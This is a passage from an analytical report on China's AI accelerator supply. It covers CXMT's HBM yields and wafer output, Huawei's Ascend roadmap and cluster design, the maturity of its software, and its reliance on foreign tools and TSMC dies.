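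The 70% stacking yield in the model of CXMT is for eight-layer HBM3. If all of that loss came from the layers, with each equally likely to fail, 59% of twelve-layer stacks made by the same process would work. Making twelve-layer stacks instead of eight-layer ones from the same supply of good dies would produce 44% fewer working stacks and 16% less working memory (own arithmetic). A Huawei chip with room for only four stacks might still need the taller ones, because each holds 50% more memory.

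CXMT can't turn its huge DRAM capacity into an equal supply of HBM. It needs extra machines to thin the dies, make the vias that connect them, and bond them into stacks, and US export controls cover some of those machines. Even with the machines, it gets far fewer bits from each wafer than it does with ordinary DRAM.

### CXMT's progress from HBM2 to HBM3E

CXMT began developing HBM in 2023, according to 조's Korean article *중국 CXMT 맹추격, 올해 HBM3·내년 HBM3E 양산 목표*, which is based on DIGITIMES reporting. Its first product was a four-layer version of HBM2, an old and fairly slow generation. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that CXMT had begun mass production about two years early. But that December, TrendForce relayed reports that CXMT was still sending samples to customers and would not begin even low-volume production until around mid-2025. Early reports of "mass production" at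 CXMT can evidently refer to very small amounts of memory.

HBM3 has been late too. CXMT had aimed to mass-produce it in the first half of 2026, but in April its orders for materials and parts were still only large enough for samples, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. An industry source told the site that mass production that year looked unlikely. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported a delay to the second half of the year. CXMT's orders are better evidence than the announced schedules, because a factory cannot make stacks in volume without the parts.

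By the end of August, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory and hoped to use it in products in 2027, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this "risk production," which means making chips before the manufacturer and its customers have finished approving them. On October 28, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent out a standard design and a second version with changes meant to improve yields, and that it expected to begin limited production within two months.

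Wang and colleagues had suggested in June that CXMT might skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E. One possible reason is that even the smaller version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT needs stacks of 24 gigabytes. The report reposted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* describes CXMT's HBM3 die as holding 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes, so an eight-layer stack would hold only 16 gigabytes. CXMT would need twelve layers of that die to reach 24 gigabytes, but only eight layers of a 24-gigabit HBM3E die. If the 16-gigabit figure is right, eight-layer HBM3 would have too little capacity for the 950DT even at a good yield.

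### Where the losses occur

Some accounts of CXMT's HBM3E give a yield of about 30% in wafer processing and 70% in stacking. MegaObzor's *CXMT запускает производство памяти HBM в форм-факторе HBM3E* gives a confused version of these numbers, and the Reuters report in The Standard does not separate the two yields. The figures probably come from estimates for HBM3, which disagree about which steps cause the losses.

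Sources told the Korean newspaper Chosun that 25% to 30% of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 stacks worked at first and that about 70% of those passed the final tests. The overall yield was therefore 18% to 21%, as the Russian technology site iXBT explains in *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026). The sources blamed the vias and the stacking more than the DRAM dies. SemiAnalysis instead applies its 35% figure to dies on the wafer and its 70% figure to all later steps. The two calculations give overall yields of about 20% and 25%, so the Reuters range is consistent with both and can't be used to tell which is right.

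Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle, although in their model most of the memory is lost before stacking begins. They also consider packaging more manageable because it depends less on US-restricted tools. The low die yield in their model is plausible. ZDNet Korea put the yield of ordinary DRAM on G4 at around 70% in November 2025. If an HBM die were twice the size, randomly scattered defects alone would cut this to 49% (own arithmetic). HBM dies also have to meet stricter requirements.

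How CXMT could raise its yield depends on which account is right. If SemiAnalysis is right, raising the stacking yield to 90% would lift the overall yield only from about 25% to 32%, while raising the share of dies that pass the wafer test to 60% would lift it to 42% with no improvement in stacking (own arithmetic). Much of the improvement in wafer-test results could come from CXMT's experience with ordinary DRAM. If Chosun's sources are right, progress depends more on vias and bonding, which CXMT and its packaging partners have little experience doing at volume.

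It is also unclear whether the 20% to 30% reported by Reuters covers all the dies CXMT makes or only the stacks it builds. If it covers only stacks, and half the dies have already failed on the wafer, then 10% to 15% of CXMT's HBM dies end up in a product. *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (고, 2026) also gives 20% to 30%, but it came out a few days after the Reuters report and may be repeating that figure.

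### Whether CXMT's HBM3E is fast enough

CXMT's HBM3E seems slower than is usual for that generation. According to The Standard, one of Reuters' sources said that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E.

For the 950DT, this is close to the difference between enough and not enough. Huawei advertises 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so each of the four stacks has to supply 1 terabyte per second. A standard stack has 1,024 data connections:

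*bandwidth = 1,024 × speed of each connection ÷ 8*

| Memory | Speed per connection | Bandwidth per stack (own arithmetic) | Four stacks (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM3 sample, late 2025 | 4.4 gigabits per second | 0.56 TB/s | 2.3 TB/s |
| Standard HBM3 | 6.4 | 0.82 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s |
| Needed for the 950DT | 7.8 | 1.0 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Fastest standard HBM3E | 9.6 | 1.23 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |

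The figure for CXMT's sample is not very reliable, because it comes from the research firm Counterpoint by way of the same forum thread. The top speed of standard HBM3E comes from Tom's Hardware. If CXMT's HBM3E only matched standard HBM3, a 950DT would have about 18% less bandwidth than Huawei promises (own arithmetic), but still twice as much as the cheaper 950PR.

Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that departs from the industry's standard interface, which could make up for slower memory, for example by having more connections per stack. But the Russian accounts put CXMT's vias at about 3,000 per layer, and MegaObzor gives more than 8,000 for SK Hynix's HBM3. If these numbers are comparable, CXMT would have to make many more vias on each die, which is one of the steps it already has trouble with.

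### What 10,000 wafers a month would produce

CXMT has not published the size of its HBM die, and neither SemiAnalysis nor Epoch AI gives a number of dies per wafer, so the following example assumes 500. A 300 mm wafer fits about 525 dies of 11 by 11 mm, roughly the footprint of an HBM3 stack (own calculation). Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 units of the 950DT in 2026 implies a similar number, about 430 dies per wafer at an overall yield of 25% or 530 at 20%, if 80% of the finished chips survive packaging (own arithmetic).

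At 500 dies per wafer, 10,000 wafers contain 5 million dies, enough for 625,000 eight-layer stacks if none were lost. In the table, "overall yield" means the share of these dies that end up in a working stack. The last two columns assume the same packaging yield of 80% and that every stack goes into a 950DT.

| Overall yield | Usable stacks per month (own arithmetic) | 950DTs per month before packaging losses (own arithmetic) | Finished 950DTs per year (own arithmetic) | H100-equivalents per year (own arithmetic) |
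|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62,500 | 15,600 | 150,000 | 76,000 |
| 20% | 125,000 | 31,300 | 300,000 | 152,000 |
| 50% | 312,500 | 78,100 | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 70% | 437,500 | 109,400 | 1,050,000 | 531,000 |

The row for 10% covers the possibility that Reuters' sources were counting only finished stacks. A larger die would lower every row in proportion.

Low yields also make each stack expensive. CXMT has to make 40 dies for each working stack of eight at a 20% yield, compared with about 11 at 70% (own arithmetic). One of Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign memory. Chinese chip designers may pay anyway, because HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

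At a 20% yield, the 30,000 HBM wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects from CXMT at the end of 2026 would be enough for 900,000 950DTs a year (own arithmetic). This is hard to reconcile with "limited production" at the same date. CXMT may be running far fewer wafers than expected, or its yields may be closer to the table's first row. In either case, Epoch AI's forecast for 2027 could be too high even if CXMT improves on schedule.

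### The pull of ordinary memory

CXMT has enough wafers in total. Wang and colleagues expect it to have capacity for 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000 and about half of Samsung's 720,000. Digital Today cites earlier reports that CXMT planned to use 60,000 wafers a month for HBM3 in 2026, about a fifth of its capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates half that number, which is more believable given CXMT's delays.

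Ordinary DRAM is a very good business at the moment. By Wang and colleagues' figures, CXMT's average selling price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three consecutive quarters up to the start of 2026, or more than fourfold in total (own arithmetic). A wafer of HBM has less than a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so HBM would have to sell for more than three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and it also costs more to process.

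CXMT's HBM yields and the number of wafers it allocates to HBM are likely to rise or fall together. While most of its HBM fails, CXMT loses a lot of ordinary memory sales for every wafer it diverts. Better yields would reduce that loss and make it easier to justify using more wafers for HBM. Many forecasts treat yield and wafer supply separately, so they probably understate how much output would change if CXMT learned faster or slower than expected.

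The government could tell CXMT to make HBM even at a loss. State investors held over 30% of the company after its stock market listing, according to Wang and colleagues, and the city of Hefei had supported it through almost a decade of losses. Alibaba also has a reason to push for more HBM, since it owns almost 4% of CXMT and its T-Head unit is testing the memory. CXMT can afford to try because its listing raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), according to The Tribune, nearly twice the 29.5 billion yuan it had planned to spend.

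More money will not quickly get CXMT many extra wafers. Wang and colleagues doubt that the company can expand much faster than planned, because factories take so long to build. For the next two years, any additional HBM would mostly have to come from better yields or from wafers that CXMT now uses for ordinary memory.

### Other Chinese memory makers

China's other memory companies are unlikely to make up for slow progress at CXMT before 2028. The closest to production is probably XMC, a chip manufacturer in Wuhan. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production* cites a 2024 Reuters report that XMC was developing HBM packaging methods. Epoch AI makes only a small allowance for XMC, and there is little direct evidence for even that. Mujtaba writes that Chinese DRAM makers are sampling their first HBM3, but samples are weak evidence of how much they can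 produce.

In 2025, YMTC, China's largest maker of flash storage chips, was preparing to make DRAM and exploring an HBM partnership with CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware. YMTC has years of experience with hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder. The HBM industry is moving toward this method for taller stacks. That experience should help less with CXMT's current eight-layer stacks, which use solder, and YMTC still has to learn to make DRAM dies.

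JHICC, a DRAM maker in Fujian province, is further behind, as is SwaySure, Huawei's reported partner in a new DRAM factory. Epoch AI expects both to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030 but gives no figure for either.

Huawei's own memory designs, such as HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, add to China's supply only if a factory other than CXMT's makes the dies. If CXMT makes them, they are already part of CXMT's output, and adding the two together would count the same wafers twice.

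### How quickly yields could rise

SK Hynix began mass production of eight-layer HBM3E in March 2024, and by May an executive put the yield near 80%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets*. Outside estimates had been 60% to 70%, according to TrendForce. But SK Hynix had already been making HBM for about a decade, so CXMT cannot realistically be expected to reach that yield as quickly.

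Samsung's trouble with HBM is a better warning for CXMT. Samsung also began making HBM3E commercially in 2024, but its HBM3 and HBM3E reportedly overheated and failed Nvidia's tests until 2025 (SamMobile, 2026). It has far more DRAM capacity than CXMT and long experience with HBM, yet it needed at least a year to fix the problem. It was still aiming for a yield of just 70% on HBM4E, two generations later, before the planned launch in the first half of 2027.

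Micron went from HBM2E to HBM3E in early 2024 without producing HBM3 in volume. It doesn't publish its yields, but it took 18% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in The Standard. Skipping a generation can therefore work, but Micron started with better DRAM than CXMT has and could buy whatever tools it needed.

CXMT's experience with DDR5, the current standard for ordinary computer memory, gives some reason to expect it to learn quickly. Fan and Li's *South Korean press challenge CXMT's 80% DDR5 yield claims* reports that Chinese media put the early yield at 80%, while BusinessKorea put it at 10% to 20%. Later reports suggest that 80% was much too high. In July 2025 the yield was just above 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025*, and CXMT had needed new photomasks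 to fix faults at high and low temperatures. By November, estimates for ordinary DRAM on the same process had risen to about 70%. If BusinessKorea's early figure was right, CXMT's yield rose by 50 percentage points or more in roughly a year.

CXMT's HBM yield has improved more slowly. The Korean report in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* put it at 10% to 20% in late 2025, and Reuters' sources put it at 20% to 30% a year later. The gain was about 10 percentage points, although CXMT also moved from HBM3 to the more difficult HBM3E over that year. Jeongdong Choe, an executive at the chip analysis firm TechInsights, had told ZDNet Korea that CXMT would struggle to reach 40% by mid-2026, and it fell well short of that.

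Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 implies an overall yield of about 41%, if CXMT's wafers hold 500 dies of 3 gigabytes each and 80% of chips survive packaging (own arithmetic). CXMT would have to average this yield on wafers started between August 2027 and July 2028. The next table shows how the forecast changes at other yields, with the same number of HBM wafers and the same chip design. The last column estimates how many advanced wafers SMIC would need to make all of China's accelerators that use domestic HBM.

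| Overall HBM yield for 2028's chips | Huawei's output from Chinese HBM (own arithmetic) | Logic wafers needed per month, all designers (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 million H100-equivalents | 6,000 |
| 41%, implied by Epoch AI | 1.0 million | 12,000 |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 15,000 |
| 70% | 1.7 million | 20,000 |

A yield of 30% to 50% seems most likely for those wafers. Another gain of 10 percentage points a year would put CXMT in the lower part of that range. The upper part is possible too, because volume production should speed up learning by giving engineers many more failed stacks to examine. The range corresponds to about 0.7 million to 1.2 million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic). To reach 70% by then, CXMT would have to match SK Hynix within about a year of starting volume production, with older DRAM and more restricted tools. People familiar with CXMT told The Information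 that it was three to five years behind the leaders, according to The Tribune.

Faster learning at CXMT would also make logic wafers a tighter limit than memory sooner. If SMIC's advanced capacity and Huawei's phone production stayed at their estimated 2026 levels, this would happen in 2028 once CXMT's yield passed about 40% (own arithmetic).

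## Whether weaker chips in larger numbers can do frontier work

No chip that Huawei sold in 2026 matches the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. So forecasters who agree on how many Ascend chips Huawei will make can still disagree about how many are good enough for frontier work.

The strictest standard for a frontier chip is parity with Nvidia's best current one. That is a reasonable test of whether Huawei can compete for customers, but it is too strict for training. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) credits DeepSeek's rise to the A800 and H800, weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first US export controls. A more lenient standard asks for a chip at least as good as the H100. The most lenient counts any accelerator that can join a large training cluster, since a lab can make up for weak chips by using more of them. But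 RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and make the work harder to divide.

### Huawei's roadmap

The specifications in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Arithmetic is faster in FP4 (4-bit) than in FP8 (8-bit) but less precise, so labs mostly train models with 8 or 16 bits and use 4 bits mainly to run finished ones.

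| Chip | Release | FP8, PFLOPS | FP4, PFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth | H100-equivalents (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Q1 2025 | None (about 0.8 at 16 bits) | None | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 |
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.5 |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.5 |
| 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 1.0 |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 1.0 |
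| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 1.8 |
| 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | 3.6 |

Some of these chips are weaker in practice. *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's accelerators, lists two versions of the 950PR from Huawei's white paper, with FP8 speeds of 0.80 and 0.92 PFLOPS. At those speeds, the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would equal 305,000 to 348,000 H100s instead of 379,000 (own arithmetic).

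Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation*, released on September 17, 2026, moves the 960DT three quarters earlier than planned and the 960PR one quarter earlier. Epoch AI's model, which predates the announcement, treats the 960 as Huawei's main chip of 2028 and relies on guesses about the 980.

The new roadmap changes one of Epoch's headline comparisons. Epoch expected Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to 17.5 times in 2027, based on the FP4 speeds of Nvidia's Rubin and Huawei's 950. Rubin's lead would be about nine times over the 960DT and about four times over the 960PR (own arithmetic). Much of this improvement is only in FP4. Huawei doubled the 960PR's planned FP4 speed and left its FP8 speed unchanged. Compared with the 970's original targets of 4 PFLOPS in FP8 and 8 in FP4, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, the new plan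 makes the chip much better at running models and slightly worse at training them.

Memory could still limit the 960DT. At a press roundtable, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu, said the 960's specifications had not changed and there could be no 960 without progress in HBM, according to a Chinese transcript published by China Economic Net. If the 960DT has eight memory stacks, each must supply 1.2 TB/s, close to the maximum for standard HBM3E (own arithmetic). CXMT's HBM3E reportedly performs more like HBM3, which supplies about 0.8 TB/s per stack. The first 960DTs may therefore be scarce or depend on foreign memory.

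By our calculation, the 960DT needs about 285 gigabytes of memory for each H100-equivalent of computing power. That is the same as the 144-gigabyte version of the 950DT and 50% more than the 96-gigabyte version. If Huawei moved scarce Chinese HBM from the 96-gigabyte 950DT to the 960DT in 2027, it would get a third less computing power from each gigabyte.

The new figures make little difference to the 2030 estimate. Epoch guessed the 980's memory capacity exactly, but put its computing power at about 4 H100-equivalents, and the new figure is 3.6. Correcting this lowers the optimistic scenario from about 15 million H100-equivalents to just under 14 million (own arithmetic).

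### Why the 950PR does without HBM

A language model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It can load part of the model from memory and use it on thousands of words, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it loads. In the second, called decode, the chip writes the answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it has to read the model's weights again, along with the stored results of its earlier work on the conversation, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed.

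Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, which lets it save scarce HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI compares the 950PR to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same FP4 speed and memory bandwidth and also uses memory that is cheaper than HBM.

Training is more like prefill than decode because the chip processes long stretches of existing text in parallel. The 950PR may therefore be better suited to training than Huawei's marketing suggests. Relative to its arithmetic speed, it has almost as much memory bandwidth as the H100. The 950PR can perform about 625 FP8 operations for each byte it reads from memory, and the H100, with a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, can perform about 590 (own arithmetic). The 950PR also has more memory than the H100's 80 gigabytes, and its links to other chips are as fast as the 950DT's.

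Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the 950PR. The model has to generate huge numbers of answers and learn from the good ones, and generating them is decode work. A lab could use 950DTs to generate the answers and 950PRs to update the model. But Huawei recommends the 950DT for training, so counting 950PRs as training chips means guessing what labs would do if they couldn't get enough better chips.

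The 960PR will probably use the same kind of memory as the 950PR, since both have 12.5 GB/s of bandwidth per gigabyte of capacity, while the 960DT has 33 (own arithmetic).

### How many chips pass each standard

The next table applies the three standards to Huawei's chips, using Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026 and its forecast of Chinese HBM for 2028.

| Standard | 2026 | 2028 (own arithmetic) |
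|---|---|---|
| Parity with Nvidia's best | None | None |
| At least an H100 in arithmetic | None | About 940,000 with Chinese HBM, plus any 960PRs |
| Able to join a large training cluster | 750,000 with HBM, or 1.5 million with the 950PRs | About 940,000 with Chinese HBM, plus any 960PRs |

The 970 should slightly exceed the FP4 speed of Nvidia's B300, but Nvidia expects to sell much faster chips by 2028. The H100 standard, by contrast, excludes every Ascend in 2026 but includes every new one in 2028.

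The estimate of 940,000 chips assumes that Huawei has 270 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM in 2028 and puts 288 gigabytes in each chip. If CXMT's yield is between 30% and 50%, Huawei could make roughly 0.7 million to 1.2 million chips. The number would be the same for 960DTs and 970s, which have equal memory capacity. But if every chip were a 970, their combined computing power would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents instead of just under 1 million (own arithmetic). Huawei is unlikely to make only 970s, because the 970 needs memory 50% faster than the 960DT's.

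The number of 960PRs depends instead on the supply of logic wafers. If a 960PR needs twice as much logic silicon as a 950, every 10,000 wafers a month that SMIC could spare would make about 1.2 million 960PRs a year, assuming the same defect density as in earlier examples (own arithmetic).

Other Chinese designers would add to these totals. DIGITIMES's 2026 forecast for all Chinese vendors is about 600,000 units higher than Epoch's estimate for Huawei alone (own arithmetic). At least some of these chips are meant for large clusters. Moore Threads and the cloud business of the online retailer JD plan to build one with 100,000 GPUs, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). In 2028, other designers' share of CXMT's HBM could support another 400,000 H100-equivalents if their chips used memory as efficiently as Huawei's (own arithmetic).

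The 2026 figures are probably higher than the number of chips labs could use that year. Huawei's (2026) English summary of the roundtable quotes Xu as saying that large-scale supply of the 950DT would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that the supply of 950PRs was "not very big." Labs would therefore have mainly the 430,000 910Cs, which use foreign HBM.

A strict cutoff at the H100 also makes too much of small differences in speed. The 960's planned FP8 speed is only 1% above the H100's. Huawei sells versions of the 950DT with up to 22% fewer working cores than the best version (own arithmetic). If it does the same with the 960, the weaker versions will fall below the cutoff even though they are almost as useful. The most useful measure for training is the total computing power of all the chips that can work in a large cluster, minus what is lost when they work together.

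### How Huawei links its chips

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results many times a second, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. Nvidia keeps most of this traffic inside a rack of 72 very fast chips. Each chip can send 900 GB/s to the others in the rack, but only about 100 GB/s to chips outside it.

Huawei uses fast links to join a much larger group of chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical cables between racks. Each chip can send about 400 GB/s to any other, even when all of them are sending at once.

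The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to extend this to 8,192 chips. At full size it would fill 160 cabinets and have about as much FP4 computing power as 17 of Nvidia's B300 racks. Its memory bandwidth would equal that of 57 of them (own arithmetic), so it should compare much better with Nvidia's racks at running models than at training them.

Xu argues that Huawei's chip designs are sound but that China's manufacturing processes hold them back, and that Huawei already leads the world in connecting chips. In the Chinese transcript, he says that the bandwidth of Nvidia's latest system drops from 1.8 TB/s inside the rack to 0.2 TB/s outside it, while Huawei's links between racks reach up to 0.8 TB/s. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, adds that Nvidia's data must change protocols to leave the rack, which takes at least a microsecond. Huawei uses one protocol, UnifiedBus,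 and says the same handover takes about 150 nanoseconds.

Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best with large systems, but does not accept that thousands of chips can work as a single computer without major compromises. The Atlas 950 connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight of those groups in the full system. Neighboring chips have fast connections, but data for a distant chip must pass through shared links that can become congested. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but the data can arrive more slowly. A better measure is how much data one half of the system can send to the other per second, which Huawei hasn't published.

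The design is better suited to models that consist of many small "expert" networks and use only a few of them for each word, as many large models do. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are small. The software still has to keep most of the traffic local.

Huawei has publicly shown much less than the full design. In July 2026 it displayed an Atlas 950 with 1,024 cards, according to Tom's Hardware. That is the size of one group in Epoch's description, so the display did not demonstrate the top network layer, which would join eight groups.

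Huawei also says that a cluster of 256,000 cards is "currently being deployed and tested." It was probably far from complete, because it would need more than the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026, and Xu said at the same event that volume supply had not begun.

The next generation of SuperPoDs will be smaller. Huawei had planned to connect 15,488 Ascend 960s in one SuperPoD, but the Atlas 960E it announced in September connects up to 4,096. dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) reports that the analyst Rui Ma questioned the company's plans for scaling up because of this change. Huawei may have found that very large SuperPoDs are not worth the added complexity, since it can still connect many smaller ones into a cluster.

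### What the larger systems lose

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into training the model. Huawei says communication takes up over 40% of training time in clusters built from ordinary servers. In its simulations, a cluster of 100,000 chips had 2.75 times the MFU when built from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers.

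The 40% figure can't account for all of that gain. If communication took 40% of the time, eliminating it would raise MFU only 1.67-fold. For a 2.75-fold gain, the chips in ordinary servers would have to spend about 64% of their time waiting (own arithmetic), or the SuperPoDs would have to help in some other way. Xu says tests have confirmed a large improvement, but he gives no figure. A simulated comparison with Huawei's weaker setup also doesn't show how an Ascend cluster compares with one built from Nvidia's chips.

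*Ascend 910* gives a power limit of 600 watts for Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which contains the slower version of the 950PR. At that limit, the card would use almost 1,500 watts per H100-equivalent (own arithmetic), about twice the H100's maximum of 700 watts. If each 950DT also uses 600 watts, 256,000 of them would need about 154 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking (own arithmetic). Liao considers roughly 200,000 chips a fairly conservative size for a cluster, given how the Chinese grid delivers power to a single site.

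The links need power too. An Atlas 960E built with ordinary optics would need 48,000 optical modules, or about 12 per chip. Huawei instead plans to use 5,500 optical units of its own, mounted close to the processors. It says this will save over 550 kilowatts, which is about 134 watts per chip (own arithmetic).

Larger clusters also break down more often. During training, one failed or slow accelerator can hold up all the others, and after a failure the lab usually has to return to the last saved copy of the model. If each accelerator failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have a failure every 26 minutes. A cluster with the same computing power would need about 198,000 Ascend 950DTs and would have a failure every 13 minutes (illustrative figures and own arithmetic).

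Huawei says that its new optical units double the time between faults and that an Atlas 960E will be available 99.8% of the time. If 25 of these systems had to work at once to train a model on about 100,000 chips, and their faults were independent, all 25 would be available about 95% of the time (own arithmetic). That would be good enough for training, but the 99.8% is Huawei's own figure for a system that customers have not yet used.

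### Software and experience with training

The best-known attempt to train a frontier model on Ascends failed. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI, which reports this second-hand, does not specify which Ascend chips DeepSeek used or what went wrong. It presents the failure as evidence that CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

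Software can matter as much as the chip. Epoch cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 words or word fragments per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. A lab that switches to Ascend chips could therefore get much less than the advertised performance until someone rewrites and tunes its programs for them.

One measurement suggests a smaller loss. *Ascend 910* cites a report on research by DeepSeek that found the 910C had 60% of an H100's performance when running models. Based on its specifications, it should have about 80%, so it delivered roughly three-quarters of its expected performance relative to the H100 (own arithmetic). The loss could well be greater when training on thousands of chips, because communication between chips and failures make training harder.

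The 950 should be easier to program than earlier Ascends. Huawei gave up some die space to support the programming model that CUDA is based on, in which many small threads run side by side. It has also released much of CANN as open source and is making its chips work with common tools such as PyTorch.

Liao told journalists that the software gap had narrowed greatly over the previous 18 months. In the Chinese transcript, he says new models have become so complex that labs can't get good performance from standard PyTorch and CUDA code. They have to write large pieces of low-level code in newer languages, where CUDA gives them less of an advantage. This is plausible, and Epoch also thinks Chinese labs could help Huawei improve quickly by finding and reporting faults. But Epoch puts Huawei's CANN software years behind CUDA. Huawei counts 5,270 active Ascend developers a month, according to The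 Indian Express, which is few for a company that wants to replace Nvidia in China.

The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese labs still use domestic chips more for running models than for training them. Xu expects this to change in 2027 because the 950DT has done well in training tests, and expects the main limit to be how many Huawei can supply.

Most of Huawei's existing customers have much smaller systems than frontier training requires. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers. If each supernode has 384 chips, that works out to an average of about 1,000 chips per customer. Huawei calls 100,000 chips the baseline for training the best models. Some customers must have far more than the average, but the number of supernodes shipped is weak evidence that Ascend chips can train a frontier model.

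Labs can probably do frontier training on Huawei's Ascend chips once they have enough 950DTs or 960DTs and have spent time adapting their software. The failures and delays so far suggest that the first large runs will be inefficient. A lab with no better option would have a strong reason to keep trying, which DeepSeek lacked while it could still use Nvidia's chips.

### LogicFolding

In the long term, Huawei plans to make each chip stronger by stacking its circuits. Its method, LogicFolding, uses hybrid bonding to join two layers of silicon into one processor. Signals that would have crossed the chip on long wires can then take a short vertical path, which saves time and power.

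The first product to use LogicFolding is the Kirin 9050, a 2026 phone chip. Huawei says the technique raised the chip's transistor density by 53.5% and the energy efficiency of its main processor cores by 41%, according to Global Times (2026). Density here means transistors per square millimeter of chip footprint, counting both layers. Two full layers would double it, but Huawei folds only the most critical parts. Epoch AI notes that the power savings and the reported 13% increase in clock speed come from different settings, so a phone can't have both at once.

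Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. At a defect density where about half of stacked phone chips would work, only about 12% of stacks with layers the size of an Ascend 950 die would work (own arithmetic), and about 1% of stacks with 800-square-millimeter layers. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but Epoch thinks LogicFolding relies mostly on machines that bond whole wafers before they are cut into dies.

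Heat is another obstacle to stacking logic chips. A phone chip uses around 10 watts, or about 7 watts per square centimeter. At its 600-watt limit, an Atlas 350 card uses about 75 watts per square centimeter of logic silicon (own arithmetic). Stacking two such layers would put almost twice as much heat into the same area, and heat from one layer would have to pass through the other. Large stacks are also harder to align, supply with power and keep flat.

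Huawei therefore plans to refine LogicFolding on three more generations of phone chips, which sell by the tens of millions, before using it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell stacked chips two years earlier, made on a much denser process. Nvidia's chip would then have nearly four times as many transistors per square millimeter of footprint as the Ascend 970.

LogicFolding would give Huawei stronger chips but fewer per wafer, because stacking saves no wafer area. Computing power per wafer would rise only if the circuits were faster or more efficient, and low yields in the first years could cancel out that gain.

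## How much of the output depends on foreign tools and parts

SMIC and CXMT make their wafers largely on foreign machines, and many of the Ascends that Huawei has shipped contain foreign dies or foreign memory. A stockpiled die can go into only one chip, while a lithography machine can print wafers for many years with repairs and spare parts. A complete cutoff would therefore reduce some of Huawei's output within months and the rest much more slowly.

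### Logic dies from TSMC

In 2024 Huawei got around US export controls by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a company called Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Reverse engineering showed that the dies matched those in Huawei's 910B. Blablová and Rahman (2025) recount in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and said it had followed the rules.

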